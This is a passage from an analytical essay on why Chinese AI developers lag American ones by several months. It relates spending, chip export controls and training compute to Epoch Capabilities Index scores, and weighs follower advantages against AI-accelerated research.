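Alibaba's plans changed when chips became harder to get. In September 2026 it set a target of 20 GW of data-centre capacity by 2032 (China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026)). Two months later, days after Washington announced new limits on overseas computing, Wu said the target might come down and that Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese chips and their supply chain (钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). Alibaba was also running short of cash flow, so the limits may not have been the only reason, but nothing suggests that it had become less interested in AI. Tencent's president, Martin Lau,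 called the new restrictions "unfortunate" (Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026)).

Some companies have tried to get chips that the United States doesn't allow them to buy, a legal risk they would have no reason to take if they were content with little computing. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese report from June 2026, which describes large technology companies increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries. In the leaked minutes, Liang says that DeepSeek can obtain some "noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Huawei had also allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which have about as much processing power as 5,300 of Nvidia's Blackwells, or about 1% of the number in xAI's Colossus 2.

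There is also evidence that Chinese companies preferred to spend on other things, at least before 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, when Wu gave his speech about superintelligence, Alibaba spent 35 billion yuan on a price war in food delivery, according to 凤凰网. Its capital expenditure that quarter was about 32 billion. Alibaba therefore could have spent more on AI, though it may not have been able to buy enough chips. A year later, it had cut its spending on food delivery and raised its capital expenditure to 50.5 billion.

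DeepSeek, too, could probably have raised money long before it did. It relied on Liang's wealth until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed the company into seeking outside investors, according to The Information. It had raised $7 billion by June and planned to expand its computing capacity. Liang's earlier refusal of outside money looks like a real preference, but he gave it up after a large American advance.

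Luong's March 2026 paper presents the gap in data-centre spending as a sign that America gives higher priority to scaling up its models. It cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that China's main cloud companies would spend about the same in 2026 as in 2025, when they spent less than $40 billion. But by the end of September, Alibaba's and Tencent's spending, plus one quarter of Baidu's, had already reached about $47 billion. Higher prices for chip components account for part of the increase, but such a rapid rise is hard to reconcile with a settled preference for low spending.

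The government's preferences are clearer in its chip policy. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, prioritizing demand for Chinese chips, which probably left Chinese developers with less computing power. But Beijing also has some interest in the frontier. Its national AI fund invested in DeepSeek's first funding round after Liang had told investors that he put AGI ahead of short-term profit.

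## Does lower investment explain the lag?

China's shortage of computing power could explain its whole lag, and lower investment is one reason for the shortage. American companies spend several times as much as Chinese ones but lead by only months, mainly because capability rises slowly with compute. The advantages of being a follower also seem to have shortened the lag a little.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5

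Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵, almost 16 times as many, to train GPT-5, released three months earlier, though Epoch marks that figure as speculative.

Better training methods can make up for less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a sixteenfold saving takes

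log 15.7 / log 6 ≈ 1.5 years

or about 18 months. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 (146.8), which were only about seven months older than Kimi.

Much of this discrepancy comes from comparing two different kinds of gap. The 18 months are how long Moonshot would need to reach GPT-5's level if it never used more compute. The seven months are how long American developers took to get from Moonshot's level to GPT-5's. They increased their compute over that time, so they progressed faster than they would have through better methods alone.

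The formula that Ho and colleagues use makes it possible to work out the backward-looking gap:

capability = k ln F + b

Here F is the number of operations, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained the models in each family the same way but with different amounts of compute. Converted to ECI points, k is about 4, so ten times as much compute adds about 9 points. Better methods add about 7 points a year.

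With a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute and equally good methods, a model would score 11 points lower. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5, and three months of progress in methods would add back almost 2 points, for a score of about 141. American developers, improving by 14 points a year, had reached 141 about eight months before GPT-5, or 11 months before Kimi. The difference in compute therefore predicts a lag of 11 months, but the actual lag was seven. For the lag to be that short, Moonshot must have got about three times as much out of each operation as the formula implies.

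Even that factor of three is doubtful. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly saving in compute range from a factor of 1 (no saving) to a factor of 50, mostly because the three Llama families give different values of k. With the values from Llama 3.1, Kimi should have scored 5.5 points below GPT-5. It scored 5 points below, so there would be nothing left to explain. With the values from Llama 2, the expected gap is almost 12 points. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result least, but they don't know why it differs.

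Chinese models give a separate estimate of how fast methods are improving. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 139.3. Kimi K2 Thinking, released less than ten months later, took almost the same amount and scored nearly 6 points more. That is about 7 points a year, the same as the estimate based on Llama.

### From money to months

The same formula converts a difference in spending into an expected lag. The table assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of training compute in both countries, that their methods are equally good, and that the American frontier gains 14 points a year. The ranges come from the different Llama families.

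| Spending compared | American-to-Chinese ratio | Expected gap in ECI points | Expected lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and state spending together | 3.4 | 5 | 4 (3 to 5) |
| Capital expenditure of large technology companies, 2026 | 6.7 | 8 | 6.5 (5 to 8) |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 23 | 13 | 11 (8 to 13) |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | 111 | 19 | 16 (12 to 19) |

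The ratio for capital expenditure gives a lag of 6.5 months, close to the measured average of 6.0 to 7.3 months for January to August 2026. The closeness is partly luck. Chinese companies probably get less computing for their money when they have to use domestic chips, which should lengthen the lag, while their advantages as followers should shorten it. Much of the spending on both sides also goes to computing for customers. Still, the calculation shows that a lag of half a year is unsurprising for a country that spends a seventh as much.

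Individual companies fit the formula less well than countries do. Epoch estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. DeepSeek used almost 90 times fewer for R1, which came out a month earlier, yet the two models scored about the same, though R1 had the benefit of being a reasoning model. In July 2026, Lambert ranked Moonshot third in the world, ahead of Google and Meta, which have far more money. A rich company can evidently waste its advantage, but the United States has several and needs only one to succeed.

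### Most Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic has since revealed that the American side used less compute than many people thought. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to figures that OpenAI had published about its own models (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

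Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that its two largest model lines, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. In one calculation, he assumes 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. Anthropic also thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so its figures may be a poor guide to OpenAI's or Google's.

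These numbers allow only a rough version of the Kimi calculation for 2026. Suppose training the best Chinese models took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch's speculative estimate for Alibaba's September 2025 model, Qwen3-Max. An American model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have used almost seven times as much compute, which implies a lag of about 6.5 months. If the American model used 3 × 10²⁶, the implied lag is about ten months. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with one trillion for Qwen3-Max, so it may well have taken more compute, which would shorten both lags.

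The leading Chinese developers can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 H100s would take almost four months. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than 100 times that amount in its autumn funding round. Getting access to 25,000 such chips might be harder than paying for them.

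Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

### Experiments and customers

The final training run uses a minority of developers' research and development compute. Epoch AI found this first at OpenAI and then at MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Comparing only final runs therefore leaves out most of the research compute on both sides.

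The American advantage in experiments is probably very large. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. At the end of that year, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked to them that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100s.

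But American companies also use more of their chips to serve customers. Suppose an American developer has a million chips and uses 70% of them for customers, while a Chinese developer has 100,000 and uses 30%. That leaves the American developer 300,000 chips for research and the Chinese one 70,000, so a tenfold advantage shrinks to about fourfold. By the formula, the expected lag falls from eight months to five. The proportions are invented, but Lambert thinks lower demand has left Chinese developers a larger share of their compute for training. That share shrinks when they win customers, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

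### Why following is cheaper

If a leader has to test ten expensive ideas to find one that works, a follower that knows which one worked needs to test only that one. For example, after initial training, OpenAI's o1 was hardly better than the older GPT-4o at predicting text, but the finished model scored about 15 points higher on Anthropic's version of ECI, according to 机器之心. Nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A competitor that saw this result could go straight to reinforcement learning without first testing whether a larger base model would work better.

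Lambert thinks Chinese developers are efficient in large part because they concentrate on catching up, which costs less than pursuing the big advances that American developers put a lot of effort into.

Epoch AI doubts that copying saves so much. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so even when they know what the leaders have done, they still have to work out how to do it. American developers can also copy Chinese ones, especially when the models and methods are public, and researchers move both ways between companies with more compute and companies with less.

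One part of Kimi K3's design shows how published methods spread. To process long texts with less computation, Moonshot used a technique similar to one that researchers introduced in late 2024, building on earlier academic work. Alibaba's recent Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron models use related designs. Open research helps developers with few chips because they can't test everything themselves, but in this case Nvidia, an American company, benefited too.

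Chinese developers have worked hard on such designs because they have fewer chips. In a standard model, an operation called attention compares every token with all the tokens before it. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons. If the model picks the 2,000 most relevant earlier tokens for each new one, it needs at most 200 million comparisons, or 25 times fewer, though choosing those tokens also takes compute. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had made these calculations about ten times simpler. Kimi K3 also saves compute by using only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised parts, at a time.

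Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3. The field as a whole gains about that much every six months, since its efficiency rises sixfold a year. Moonshot's gain is impressive for one company, but it doesn't show that Moonshot is pulling ahead of American developers, who keep most of their own improvements secret.

Distillation may have helped too, but Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", as The Decoder reports.

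Together, these advantages need only equal about a threefold increase in compute to explain why Kimi K2 Thinking trailed by seven months instead of 11. Knowing what works and having a few good designs could plausibly provide that much.

### Does the lag hold down investment?

The lag also reduces investment, because customers pay most for the best models and developers spend the revenue on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for its coding models soared. It then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion, or almost 60% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

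If Moonshot spent the same share of its August revenue, it would have about $0.6 billion a year for compute, while Anthropic is spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. On those figures alone, the formula implies that Moonshot would be more than a year behind. Moonshot can stay closer than that because it also has money from investors and because following costs less than leading.

Moonshot's growth fits the same pattern, since its revenue and valuation rose sharply within weeks of Kimi K3's release. But the lag can't have caused the whole spending gap, which was already wide in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

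Good Chinese models may also reduce American investment. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees with the economic part of that argument. When customers can get something nearly as good for less, the leading companies earn lower margins, so they have less profit to reinvest and find it harder to raise money. Any such effect has been small so far, since Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

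### Why the lag could grow

By itself, faster growth in American compute would lengthen the lag only slowly. If American developers' compute grew fourfold a year and Chinese developers' grew 2.5-fold, the gap would widen by about 2 ECI points each year, adding 1.6 months to the lag.

This calculation assumes that new methods help both sides equally, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In one hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If this pattern continues above 10²⁵, developers with more compute gain more from each discovery. Ho and colleagues assumed that it doesn't, because they had too little data to test it. The progress from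 R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking shows that new methods still helped at around 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but not whether they would have helped more in a larger run.

American developers may also have found something that Chinese ones have not. Since February 2026, the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text has improved about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Growth in ECI scores has not sped up nearly as much, so it isn't clear how much the change matters.

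AI that does AI research could widen the lag much faster. Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). This research uses a lot of compute. Epoch finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. The leaders can also use models that nobody else has. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points higher than its best public model, Fable 5.2, on the company's version of ECI.

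Suppose the lag is now six months, or 7 points, and American progress doubles to 28 points a year while Chinese progress stays at 14. After a year the gap would be 21 points. The backward-looking lag would have grown only to nine months, because American developers would have covered those 21 points at the doubled pace. But China, still at its old pace, would need 18 months to reach the level American developers had by then. After two years, the backward-looking lag would be 15 months.

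Lee adds that agents, robotics and large-scale use will need more chips and electricity. Lee argues that greater efficiency has made up for a lack of money so far, but may not do so indefinitely.

### Why it might not

In the example above, the lag stops growing as soon as Chinese progress speeds up too. If that happened after one year, the lag would stay at nine months. Chinese developers can use AI in their own research, and their best models are only months behind. But they have fewer chips to run them on, and they can't use the strongest American models while those remain internal.

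American compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for long either. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. For fourfold growth to continue, worldwide capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

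A slowdown in American compute would help China only if China's own compute kept growing, which depends on chips as well as money. The state could provide the money through its proposed data centres. But if export controls and limited chip production kept China's compute from growing faster than America's, Chinese developers would still need better methods to close the gap. They have fewer chips for the experiments that produce those methods, so they would have to keep relying partly on what others discover.
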